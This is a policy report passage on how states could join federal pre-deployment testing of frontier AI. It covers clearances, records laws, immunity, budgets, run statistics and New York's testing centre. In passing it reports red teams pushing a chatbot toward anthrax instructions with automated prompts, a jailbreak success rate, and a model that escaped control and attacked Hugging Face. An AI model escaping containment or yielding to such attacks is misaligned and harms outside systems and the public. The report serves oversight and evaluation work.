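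Two provisions could save time. All federal agencies must accept a clearance that another agency granted, so a state could send someone who already holds one. In an emergency, an agency head may also disclose classified information to people who are not otherwise eligible, if necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life. The agency head could use that power to warn a hospital director about a model, but it would not cover a routine evaluation. The order creates no right that a state could enforce in court.

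### The election officials who needed clearances

State election officials have already been through the security clearance process. Russian hackers targeted voter registration files and election websites in 21 states around the 2016 election, and in January 2017 the Department of Homeland Security designated election systems as critical infrastructure. The department then offered to sponsor up to three election officials per state for clearances. In March 2018, its secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, told senators that only about 20 of 150 officials had clearances (Axios, *Nielsen*, 2018).

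The DHS inspector general's *Progress Made, But Additional Efforts Are Needed to Secure the Election Infrastructure* (2019) reports that 87 of the 100 eligible state election officials had security clearances by July 2018. Forty-three had full clearances, which took four months on average and nine at the longest. The other 44 had interim clearances, which took about two months. Four DHS employees handled these officials' clearance requests along with those of about 5,000 other state, local and tribal personnel.

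At that speed, a state that started the clearance process when it heard about a pre-deployment evaluation would miss the test. Even an interim clearance would take longer than the 30-day limit on federal review under Executive Order 14409. Current waiting times may be longer or shorter, but official figures are unreliable. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that 86% of the clearance timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate. The federal government has also had trouble clearing its own officials. The Fulcrum's *Half of election commission still awaiting security clearances* reported that, at one point, only half the members of the Election Assistance Commission, the federal body that advises states on election security, had clearances.

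DHS partly avoided the delay by offering one-day "read-ins", which gave election officials with a need to know temporary access to a classified briefing. A state health director could receive the results of an AI evaluation in the same way, but one day would be too short for someone who had to run tests or check thousands of pages of logs.

The briefings disappointed some attendees. GAO's *Election Security* (2020) reports that DHS gave 97 briefings to state and territorial election officials and 193 to local ones before the 2018 elections. Officials from two of the eight states GAO interviewed found them helpful, but officials from two others said they had heard only public information. Eight states are too few to generalize from, though the inspector general heard the same complaint. Officials also told the inspector general that DHS could take more than two weeks to declassify technical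 warning signs of an attack, by which time the information was no longer useful.

The more worrying finding for an AI evaluation is that DHS did not always provide an unclassified version. An election director could learn of a threat and be unable to explain it to the uncleared technician who maintained the voter database. Similarly, a cleared health official who learned that a model could help someone culture a pathogen would be unable to explain the danger to uncleared hospital laboratory staff. CISA, the DHS cybersecurity agency, later asked private intelligence firms to brief election officials using unclassified sources. Despite the clearance problems, seven of the eight states told GAO they were very satisfied with CISA's election work overall.

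The partnership also helped the federal government. *Trump admin tries to rebuild election security infrastructure it gutted* (Sneed, Lyngaas and Perez, 2026) reports that when the first Trump administration detected Iranian attempts to influence the election in 2020, information from state and local officials helped it understand what the Iranians were doing. This is probably the best evidence that sharing secrets with states can improve federal work.

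But the arrangement depended on continued federal support. In March 2025, CISA halted its election security work during an internal review and ended funding for the system that alerted states to threats, Votebeat (2025) reported. CISA's acting director told Congress in January 2026 that its election services, including threat briefings, "remain fully in place", according to CyberScoop. Many state officials disagreed. In March 2026, the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS, 2026) wrote to the White House that most chief election officials and their essential staff held Secret clearances, and many held Top Secret ones, but that new applications were "on hold". Newly elected officials therefore could not join the clearance programme.

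Sneed and colleagues found that states replaced some of the federal election security support they lost by hiring private security firms, running their own exercises and paying for an information-sharing platform that had been free. But states could not replace federal intelligence. Steve Simon, a former president of the secretaries' association, had warned in OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025) that classified briefings had no alternative outside the federal government. A state that relied entirely on classified AI briefings would also have no substitute if those briefings stopped.

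Distrust between the federal government and state and local officials is now mutual. Matt Crane, who leads Colorado's association of local election officials, told NPR that he was discouraging counties from giving security information to the federal government because he doubted it would stay confidential (*Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections*, 2026). A state with the same doubts would hesitate to lend CAISI a replica of its water-control system, since the replica would reveal the real system's weaknesses.

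The president can also take away an individual's access. The White House's *Memorandum on Rescinding Security Clearances and Access to Classified Information* (2025) withdrew it from several people, including Letitia James, the New York attorney general, who had sued Trump for fraud. Under *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts rarely second-guess clearance decisions. A state that wants a dependable view of federal testing should therefore have several cleared people in different offices, preferably including some career scientists.

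### Public-records laws

State public-records laws usually let anyone see a government document unless an exemption applies. The California Public Records Act gives an agency 10 days to decide whether it must release a requested record (CalMatters, *AB 370*, 2025). The requester may be a journalist, a rival company or someone acting for a foreign government. Developers worry that an overworked records officer will miss an exemption and release their safeguard designs, and CAISI has the same worry about its test questions.

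Federal law largely removes the risk that state disclosure laws will make classified information public. Under Executive Order 13549, classified information that a federal agency gives a state remains under federal control, and state disclosure laws do not apply to it. The order can override state law, which a president's order normally cannot do, because it relies on the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The act also protects some unclassified information, though it deals mainly with terrorism. It would probably cover an unclassified finding that a model could help terrorists spread a disease, but it might not cover a finding that a model deceives its testers.

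The Critical Infrastructure Information Act may fill part of the gap. It exempts information about weaknesses in systems such as power grids or hospitals from federal and state disclosure laws if a company or state voluntarily gives the information to DHS and asks for protection. A report on how a model broke into a water utility's controls might qualify, but the model's chemistry scores probably would not, because they aren't about a particular piece of infrastructure. Someone would have to submit the report to DHS separately, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

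The federal Critical Infrastructure Information Act may not protect a state's own copy of information it submits to DHS. Santa Clara County in California sent its digital base map to DHS for protection and then refused to release it to an open-government group. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2009), a state appeals court held that the Act's limits on disclosure applied to those who received the information from DHS, not to the county that had submitted it. By that reasoning, a state that tested a model on its own water system and sent the results to DHS could still have to release its own copy, unless state law protected it.

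Under California's frontier AI law, the Public Records Act does not apply to developers' reports of critical safety incidents, their summaries of risks from using models internally, or whistleblowers' reports, according to AGORA's online copy of the enacted law, *California SB 53* (2025). The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The state may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and national security.

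That law covers secrets passing from a company to California and from California to the federal government, but it does not mention federal test results sent to the state. Notes that a California observer made during a CAISI evaluation would need a different exemption from disclosure, and lawyers could spend months arguing over which one applied. A legislature that wanted its state to take part could settle this with one sentence exempting material that federal evaluators supply in confidence and the state's own notes on it. The exemption should end when the material becomes public, and the state should publish a list of what it is withholding. Otherwise officials could use the exemption to hide that they had ignored a warning.

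A professor at a state university may be the best evaluator a state can send, but the professor's emails and draft test questions may be public records. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 700* (2019) proposed an exemption for unpublished research methods, trade secrets and correspondence at California's public universities. A state without such an exemption should have the professor work on federal computers and leave the notes there.

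### What a developer could recover after a leak

If a state employee leaked the design of a developer's safeguards and a competitor copied it, the developer would struggle to recover its losses from the state. Sovereign immunity generally prevents private parties from suing a state for damages without its consent.

Congress has tried and failed to remove states' immunity from suits over other kinds of intellectual property. The Supreme Court struck down a statute that exposed states to patent suits in *Florida Prepaid v. College Savings Bank* (1999), and a similar one for copyright in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020). A federal law exposing states to trade-secret suits would probably face the same constitutional objection. The existing federal trade-secret law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, does not remove states' immunity, and the chapter it belongs to exempts otherwise lawful activity by state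 governments.

A state university is usually protected as well. In *Regents of the University of California v. Doe* (1997), a physicist sued after the university withdrew a job at a federal weapons laboratory it managed because it had concluded that he could not get a clearance. The Court held that the university kept its immunity even though the federal government had promised to cover its losses. Cities and counties do not have this immunity, so a developer would have a better claim against a city water department than against a state laboratory.

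The developer could still ask a federal court to order state officials to stop an ongoing violation of federal law, though an order would be of little use once the material was online. It could sue the leaker personally, but few state scientists could pay for a loss on that scale. It could also sue in state court, where the result would depend on how far the state had consented to be sued and whether state law capped damages.

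If the state deliberately disclosed the secret, the developer might argue that the state had taken private property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose, and that a federal agency could owe compensation for disclosing pesticide data it had promised to keep confidential. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court relied on the same principle to block a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists. If a hacker stole the secret from a badly defended state server, the developer would find it much harder to argue that the state had taken its property.

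A developer therefore has good reason to hesitate before giving a state its secrets. The simplest solution is for the state to waive its immunity in the testing agreement, up to a fixed sum, if its legislature allows that. Congress may attach conditions to a role it offers states, so it could also require the waiver from any state that joins a federal evaluation. But no payment would restore a secret once competitors had read it, so most developers would probably prefer that the state never held a copy.

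### Ways to share less

The easiest method is an open summary that any hospital or utility can read. Intelligence agencies have long used "tear-line" reports, in which the text below a marked line omits the sources and can go to people with lower clearances or none. CAISI could write its summary this way during the test, which would avoid the two-week wait that election officials complained about. The summary should identify the dangers tested, the broad result and the precautions a state should take. California's law has a useful rule for omissions, which requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security allows, and to keep the full version for five years.

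A state that has only a summary still cannot tell whether it is misleading. Splitting the test into open and closed parts would let outsiders check some of the work. University researchers could run the open part, using questions that are related to the dangerous subject but would not help an attacker, while cleared staff ran the closed part. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark has more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions of this kind, on knowledge closely related to making weapons. Its developers removed sensitive material before releasing it publicly in 2024.

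The open part of the evaluation is useful only if its results predict those of the closed part. A model might do badly on general virology questions but still be good at troubleshooting one dangerous experiment, and a state that relied on the open results would be falsely reassured. CAISI could reduce that risk by testing a set of older models on both parts and publishing whether both ranked the models in the same order. It would also have to replace the open questions regularly to keep models from overfitting to them.

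A state that doubts the federal summary could send a scientist with a security clearance to read the closed results and report back to the governor. The scientist could not repeat the details, so the two governments should agree beforehand on what the scientist may say in public. It might be enough to let the scientist say either that the summary fairly reflects the results or that it does not. The federal government would have to accept both statements in advance. If federal officials could veto the second, the scientist's silence would suggest a problem, but nobody outside would know what kind.

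A federally funded research centre could do this checking for several states at once. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the centres that Liu proposed as assessors already have secure facilities, technical staff and Defense Department contracts, and do not depend on money from developers. Liu wanted them to check the federal process and did not propose them as intermediaries for states, but they could do both. For example, a centre could take a state's question about its power grid, run the closed test and return an unclassified answer.

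Such a centre's agreement with its federal sponsor restricts outside work. This keeps the centre from depending on developers, but it might also stop the centre from working for a state without the sponsor's approval. If the sponsor were the agency whose test the state wanted to check, the centre would have an obvious reason to be cautious. It would help if the agreement named the states as clients from the start and let them see the questions put to the centre. An extra assessor also takes time, which is scarce in a 30-day review.

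The table shows the most that three people could probably see of a partly classified pre-deployment evaluation. It assumes that federal officials accept that the governor and the scientist have a need to know, and that the developer consents. None of the three has a right to any of this material.

| | Governor | Cleared state scientist | Uncleared university researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Classified questions, after signing a non-disclosure agreement | Classified questions up to the clearance level, in an approved room | Open questions only |
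| The model | A demonstration | Supervised use at a federal or company site | Supervised use in unclassified sessions, or the public version after release |
| Scores | All scores, in a briefing | All scores and the logs behind them, up to the clearance level | Scores on the open part |
| Summary | Classified and open versions | Classified and open versions, with a chance to comment on both | Open version only |

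A state would do best to use the governor, the scientist and the university researcher. The governor has the easiest access to classified scores but will rarely have time to check them. The scientist can check them but can say very little in public. The researcher can say almost anything about the open part, though a contract with the developer might limit that too.

### Does secrecy go further than security needs?

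Critics have complained for decades that the government classifies too much. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, estimated that about three-quarters of the classified material he read for it should not have been classified. The current order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide a mistake or prevent embarrassment, but the officials applying that rule are often those who would be embarrassed. The election briefings fit this complaint. If some of them contained only what was in the newspapers, the classified setting protected nothing except perhaps the government's confirmation of the news.

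Classification explains less of the federal government's silence about AI testing than it seems to. White House officials reportedly told CAISI to take down the May announcement after it had been public for weeks, so they can't have been trying to keep its contents secret. It is also unclear why the testing framework is unpublished, because companies cannot easily volunteer for a scheme whose rules they have not seen. Officials may have had good reasons for some of these decisions, but they have not given any that a state could assess.

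The case for secrecy is much stronger for the tests. A good set of questions about biological weapons is a list of the steps that experts believe an attacker would find hardest. The answer key shows how to get past them, and a log of a model's successful attempt may amount to instructions. If safeguards are reduced for testing, the logs may also contain answers that would be blocked in the public product. Even with only the scores, a criminal could work out which model is worth stealing.

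Biologists faced a similar choice about whether to withhold dangerous results in 2011, when two teams made bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets through the air. A federal advisory board first recommended leaving the details of the methods out of the published papers. In March 2012 it reversed itself after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full. One difficulty with withholding the details was that the government had no workable way to share them with the scientists and health officials who needed them. Withholding is easier to defend when the government can do this, so it has a reason to give state scientists security clearances before a dangerous result arrives.

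Evaluators can often publish scores without publishing the model's answers. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it reported that one of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. A state agency could use that figure when choosing an AI system, and it would not help anyone carry out an attack.

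The government should therefore be able to publish the subjects it tested, the general method, the number of attempts and a broad result, while keeping the questions, answers and logs closed. Some results would have to wait, for example until the developer had fixed a weakness, but the delay should last weeks or months. The classification order's default of up to 10 years would be too long for a model that may be obsolete in one. Officials who wanted to withhold even the broad result of a test should have to explain why to someone outside the centre, such as a security-cleared scientist from a state.

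## The people, computing power and model access a state would need

A state with a willing federal partner, a cleared scientist and a good confidentiality law could still be unable to test a frontier model. Testing takes specialists from several fields, computing power, special access to the model, private test questions, secure systems and enough time before release. Even the federal centre is short of money and staff.

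### What an evaluation uses

In December 2025, CAISI advertised for software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts, computational and structural biologists, and people who know how to measure AI systems in real settings, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Few people combine these skills. A biologist can tell whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory but may not know how to get the best advice out of the model.

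Finding a model's highest capabilities takes a lot of time because its performance depends on its "scaffolding", the tools and instructions that testers build around it. Evaluators have to try many set-ups, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that estimated the cost of the centre's work in 2026. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, guessed by brute force or failed because the question was flawed.

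Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows what an experienced team can do. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, describes four experts asking a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The institute's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, had also bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. A new state team shouldn't expect to work as quickly, because the British team already had its attack tools and extensive practice.

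IFP's cost model uses a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee, or about $350,000 with benefits and other costs. By the same method, ten specialists and two support staff would cost a state about $5.5 million a year, including contractors and computing. That is more than half of what Congress gives the federal centre. States could offer lower salaries, but they would get fewer applicants.

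Computing may be a smaller expense than people expect. IFP budgets it at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, but AISI has priority access to a British public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. How much computing a state needs depends on the work it does. A closed model normally runs on the developer's machines, so the tester needs only paid or donated access. An open model has to run on machines that the tester owns or rents. Research into better safeguards can use far more computing than testing.

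A state that wants to attack a model's safeguards would need a waiver from the developer, even if it pays for access to a model already on sale, because the terms of service may forbid such attacks. CAISI's agreements with developers waive those terms for its testers, as NIST (2026) explained in a March update on its AI work. Access before release is harder to get. According to IFP, even CISA, which defends critical infrastructure, still did not have Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release. A state water department would probably have to wait longer.

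The test questions also have to stay out of models' training data. Writing a private set like DualChem takes experts a long time. CAISI gets some private tests from outside organizations under research agreements, and a state could try to do the same. IFP expects a finished set of tests to last many years before it needs a major update, so most of the cost would come at the start. That seems optimistic for question sets, because models improve and questions leak. A simulated computer network might last longer if testers can change its hidden weaknesses.

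Cyber tests require a secure system that keeps intruders out and prevents the model from reaching outside networks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. A state that ran a hacking agent on an ordinary office network with internet access would put other people's computers at serious risk. Classified tests would also require staff with security clearances and a room approved for classified work.

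### How much the federal centre has

The Associated Press put the centre's budget at $10 million a year in November 2026, but in June the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan had given its appropriation as $15 million. The larger figure includes half of a $10 million loan, as IFP and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* both explain. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects in federal agencies, and was for the centre to spend over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Congress provided the other $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same amount as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

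The smaller figure, $10 million, is the better guide to what the centre can count on, because the loan is temporary. TMF's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* shows that NIST had already committed $6.2 million of the loan. The $10 million is also a maximum, since the explanatory statement for the 2026 budget, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, gives the centre "up to" that amount.

| Annual amount | What it would pay for | Status |
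|---|---|---|
| $10 million | The centre, from its appropriation | Enacted for fiscal 2026 |
| $15 million | The centre, with half the loan | Available in fiscal 2026 |
| $20 million | The centre under H.R. 9363 | House bill |
| $26 million | A minimal centre that runs basic tests | IFP estimate |
| $28 million | The centre in fiscal 2027 | Administration's request |
| $84 million | All the readiness work in the administration's AI plan | IFP estimate |
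| £66 million (about $88 million) | AISI | Current British funding |
| $100 million | The centre under the Great American AI Act | Discussion draft |

The comparison with Britain also depends on which American figure one uses. AISI's funding is roughly nine times the centre's appropriation, close to the Associated Press' ratio of eight. Transformer's ratio of "almost six times" is consistent with the $15 million figure.

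Congress agrees more on the need for the centre than on how much funding it should get. The House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, which would establish the centre in law. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise the funding to $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre would need. Transformer's sources gave a more procedural reason, saying that House rules kept the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

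The administration's fiscal 2027 request would raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*. It would also cut funding for NIST's laboratories as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Congress had not settled the matter by mid-November. The government was running on a stopgap budget due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

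AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Transformer reports that AISI's total staff is more than three times the centre's, which suggests that the centre has a few dozen people. The centre's staff test American and foreign models, write guidelines and coordinate several federal agencies. Anyone who supervised a state observer would have to stop doing one of those jobs for a while.

The difference in resources may already affect the results. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by AISI and none discovered by CAISI. However, CAISI shares its results with developers confidentially, so it may have found problems that the companies did not publicly credit to it.

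### What a second evaluator adds

AISI saw one version of a model complete a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version complete it in 6 of 10. Twenty runs are too few to tell whether the later version was twice as good at hacking.

A model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so the results of a short series of runs depend partly on luck. If one version of a model succeeds in three of ten runs and another in six, the usual 95% confidence intervals for their true success rates are about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.37, meaning that if the two versions were equally capable and nine of the twenty runs succeeded in total, chance alone would split those successes at least this unevenly 37% of the time. Even if the true rates were 30% and 60%, ten runs of each version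 would give a statistically significant result only about one time in eight.

Researchers usually plan a test so that it has 80% power at the 5% level. This means that it would detect a real difference of the chosen size four times in five, and would report a difference that doesn't exist no more than about one time in twenty. The number of runs needed for each version is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 42

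The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and 0.45 is the average of the two success rates. Fisher's test is stricter and would need nearly 50 runs of each version. Smaller differences take many more runs to detect, and telling a 30% success rate from a 40% one would take about 356 of each version.

Forty-two runs each makes 84 in total, so the computing would cost about four times as much as it did for 20. The runs can happen at the same time, but people still have to read the logs. If each log took two hours to read, 20 would take one person a week and 84 would take more than four weeks, which is about all the working hours in a 30-day federal review.

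Suppose a state repeats a federal test because it suspects officials of softening the results. The centre reported three successes in ten runs, and the state gets six. The difference could be due to chance. If the model's true success rate were 45%, two teams that each made ten runs and reported the results honestly would differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time. A matching result would not prove much either, since a softened score could match the state's by chance.

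The state would do better to ask for the federal logs, so that it could check directly whether the centre had reported its runs correctly. If it also wanted to repeat the test, it should agree with the centre beforehand on the number of runs and on how large a difference between their results would need explaining. Both teams would need to use the same model version, tools and time limit. They could then combine their runs to reduce the margin of error, which at a success rate near 45% is about 31 percentage points for ten runs, 22 for twenty and 15 for 42.

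More runs also help catch rare failures. If a dangerous behaviour appears in 5% of runs, a ten-run test will miss it about 60% of the time. Ten more runs from a state would reduce that to 36%.

Extra runs will not help if both teams use a method that cannot reveal the danger. If the federal team has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous capability and a less experienced state team has a 50% chance, both will miss it only 15% of the time, provided their mistakes are unrelated. If the state copies the federal prompts and tools, it will tend to miss the same things, and the chance that both teams miss the capability could stay close to 30%. A mediocre team with its own approach may therefore be more useful than a good one that repeats the federal test exactly. However, using different approaches also produces more false alarms. If each team independently flags 5% of safe models by mistake, almost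 10% of safe models will be flagged by at least one team.

A state has to decide what it wants to check. It can check whether the federal number is right by repeating the test exactly, which takes many runs. To find out whether the federal team overlooked something, it needs different questions or people with different knowledge.

### Sharing a team

If ten states split the cost of the $5.5 million team, each would pay about $550,000, less than two specialists would cost. The team could send one or two people to a federal evaluation on behalf of all ten, which would also spare the centre from dealing with ten separate offices.

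States already share scarce specialists in other fields. The Multistate Tax Commission, founded in 1967, audits large companies on behalf of several states. Companies challenged the arrangement because the Constitution requires Congress to approve some agreements between states. In *United States Steel Corporation v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this agreement did not need approval, partly because it gave the states no powers they lacked individually. A shared AI testing team that only advised its member states would probably not need approval either.

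States would find a shared team harder to run than to pay for. Texas might want the team to study attacks on oil refineries, while Vermont might want help with hospital fraud. A state that paid most of the cost would expect to choose the tests. The member states would have to agree on priorities every year and reserve some staff time for unexpected models.

### University laboratories

Universities employ biologists, security researchers and machine-learning specialists, so a state would not have to recruit a whole team. NIST's March update lists Carnegie Mellon and the University of Illinois, a public university, among the partners that give the federal centre private tests or data under research agreements. In 2024 NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon $6 million to set up a joint centre for research on testing AI. A grant of that size would pay for the twelve-person state team for about a year.

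University researchers want to publish their results, but a developer may forbid it. Some also receive money or computing credits from the companies whose models they would test. Doctoral students who learn to run the evaluations will graduate and may well go to work for one of those companies. The state would need to sign the contract, check for conflicts of interest and reserve researchers' time before a model arrived, because a developer could release one in August, before term starts.

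### Federal help and shared tools

States could copy an arrangement at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government. GSA announced a partnership in which CAISI would provide testing tools and advice on methods, and the two would write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. Giving states the same materials would cost little. The materials would help a state decide which AI product to buy, but its staff would not learn from them how to investigate weapons capabilities.

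To learn how to test models, state employees would need to work alongside experienced testers. NIST's recruiting page mentions guest-researcher arrangements, and IFP lists temporary staff assignments as a stopgap for the centre's own staff shortage. But a centre with a few dozen employees can teach only a few guests at once, so a training grant for states would work better if it also paid for the instructors.

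Software is easier to share. AISI gives away Inspect, its tool for running evaluations, and CAISI has published code for testing whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent. NIST also has a draft guide to running automated evaluations and a publication on the statistics involved. A competent state engineer could already use these to start testing a released model.

Shared platforms might also help keep test questions private. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation will provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. If NIST let states submit models to a platform like this, a state could get a score without keeping a copy of the questions, so it could not leak them. However, any errors in the questions would affect the state's results. A state that relied on the platform for all its testing would be getting a federal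 opinion, even if its own staff ran the tests.

A larger solution is a national AI laboratory. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department that could compete with industry for staff. The laboratory would serve the department, but Congress could let states buy tests from it, which would be cheaper than helping each state build a smaller version.

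### Testing what states know best

A state that cannot afford to hire biologists and hackers to test frontier models still employs water engineers, epidemiologists and emergency managers. IFP expects the federal centre to develop chemical and biological tests with the departments that have the expertise, instead of hiring every expert itself. The centre could draw on state employees in the same way.

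In a test of whether a model could help someone poison a city's water, a cyber specialist can confirm that the model got into the control system and changed a chemical dose. An engineer from the utility might know that a separate alarm would have stopped the pump, or that the alarm was broken and the utility couldn't afford to fix it. Either fact could change the assessment of the danger, and a federal tester would have trouble discovering it alone.

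Public health has long divided work this way. In 1999 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the FBI and the association of public health laboratories founded the Laboratory Response Network, in which state laboratories use standard federal methods to identify dangerous germs. When letters containing anthrax began to make people ill in 2001, Florida's state laboratory in Jacksonville identified the bacteria in the first patient and the CDC confirmed the result. Florida needed trained people close to the patient and a federal laboratory that would take their result seriously, but it did not need to invent its own anthrax test.

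For AI, a state could start with two engineers, for about $700,000 a year by IFP's figures, and borrow other experts from its departments for a few days at a time. States could also divide up the subjects. Illinois already has inspectors at nuclear plants, so it could cover nuclear plant emergencies, while a state with many chemical factories could cover industrial accidents. States could do much of this work on released models, without waiting for early access.

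Such a team could not check a whole federal evaluation. A water engineer can judge an attack plan but can't tell whether better prompting would have produced a more dangerous one. The two AI engineers might notice weak prompting in a cyber test but not know whether a virology test was sound. A state worried mainly about political interference would still need the federal logs and access to a broader team, probably a shared one.

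### Would states take the centre's experts?

States would recruit from a small group of people whom the federal government already has trouble attracting. Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July 2026 that testing experts could easily make more money in the private sector. He wanted an organization that could bring them into government for "tours of duty". If ten states each built a team of ten specialists, they would need 100 people, about as many as AISI's technical staff. If even a few of them came from CAISI, the country could end up with eleven weak testing teams instead of one that is too small. Each new team would also need help from the developers' engineers in the weeks before a release, when those engineers are busiest.

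This is a strong objection to separate frontier laboratories in many states, and the money for those hundred salaries would probably be better spent on the federal centre. The objection is weaker for one shared team. The centre's offices are in San Francisco and Washington, so a good engineer with a family in Ohio may not be available to it. The Associated Press also reports that people have been leaving the centre. Some of them might prefer a state job to a company one, though this is a guess, and the pay would deter many.

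The two governments could reduce the competition by sharing staff. An engineer might spend two years on the states' team and then a year on loan to the centre, with both sides agreeing not to recall anyone during a test. CAISI would still have good reason to object if a state tried to hire its only virologist, but little reason to object if a state hired the water engineer, whom CAISI was never likely to employ.

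## What states can learn from their own testing, audits and reporting laws

A state can test any model sold to the public without asking the federal government, and it can require developers to report what goes wrong. New York is preparing to do both. California has required reports since January 2026, and Illinois has passed a law that also requires audits. Most of what these states learn will come from developers or arrive after a model's release, and the states have no established way to pass most of it to CAISI.

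### New York's testing centre

Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York, on 10 November 2026. Her office promised "independent" testing of frontier systems, scientific research and training for AI safety experts (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). The announcement also blamed the federal government for failing to act (ABC Color, 2026, *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU*).

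More than 80 scientists will take part. The local news report *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) explains that they will stay at their own institutions around the state, although CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* placed them all at Binghamton. Most of them presumably have other work at their institutions. If each worked for the centre one day a week, that would equal about 16 full-time researchers, far fewer than the 100 or more technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute.

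The centre launched with two interim directors, Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who oversees research at Columbia University. The state plans to recruit nationally in subjects including hardware security, biosecurity and the behaviour of AI agents. Morrisett told CBS News that he wanted to adapt "formal methods", which use mathematical proof to show how software will behave, to keep agents from escaping the closed environments they run in. This research on defences is useful, but it could take years, and states can't use it to find out what the next models can do.

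The centre will need the new recruits for weapons testing. Before the launch, Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* listed examples of the university's AI work, including detecting AI-generated content, studying online hate speech, building robots for people with impaired vision, and one researcher's work on making large models more secure. None of the examples involves biological or chemical weapons, though other universities in the network may have people who know those subjects.

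The centre's first funding was a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg. SUNY would add $25 million in capital, according to the governor's January announcement, carried by EIN Presswire as *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*. The university's page described that $25 million as "proposed" and said the centre would use temporary premises while the university sought state money for a permanent building. By November the state had also promised operating support.

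Binghamton intends the gift to pay for people and research. The money would cover a twelve-person testing team at $5.5 million a year for about five and a half years if the centre did nothing else. The centre also has to train students and work on medicine and infrastructure, so testing will get only part of the money.

Computing is the centre's main advantage over a laboratory another state might start from nothing. The centre will use Empire AI, a $500 million consortium that gives New York's universities shared computers. About $340 million of that is public money and $160 million is private, according to ABC Color. Empire AI's newest machine, Beta, is at the University at Buffalo. In EIN Presswire's *Expanding Access to Academic Research*, Hochul called it the most powerful academic research computer in the country. The same announcement mentions a National Science Foundation programme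 to support regional AI computing, so other states may be able to get federal help with computing.

Empire AI will help New York most with open models, which researchers can run on its Beta supercomputer, examine internally and test with the safeguards removed. The consortium's half a billion dollars gives the state much less of an advantage with the closed American models that CAISI tests before release, because researchers can only send those models prompts and analyse the answers.

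### Can the centre study only what companies disclose?

New York's centre could learn more than AI companies disclose publicly. Once a company releases a model, testers can question and attack it, and they may find behaviour that the company never described or noticed. The British institute's researchers found ways around OpenAI's safeguards by experimenting, and reading the company's documents would not have been enough. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* therefore overstates the "potential hole" in the programme when it says the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly.

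From January, large developers must also send New York confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The centre will help the state's new AI office review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. It is less certain that the centre's researchers will see the summaries, because professors employed by Cornell or Columbia are not on the office's staff. The office would need a legal basis and a confidentiality agreement before sharing the summaries with them.

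Engadget is right about unreleased models. News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) quotes Hochul promising tests of "the world's most powerful AI systems", but developers may not have released the most powerful systems at any given moment. New York's law does not appear to require developers to let the centre test unreleased models. The centre could seek access by agreement, as CAISI and the British institute did, and Binghamton expects it to work with industry.

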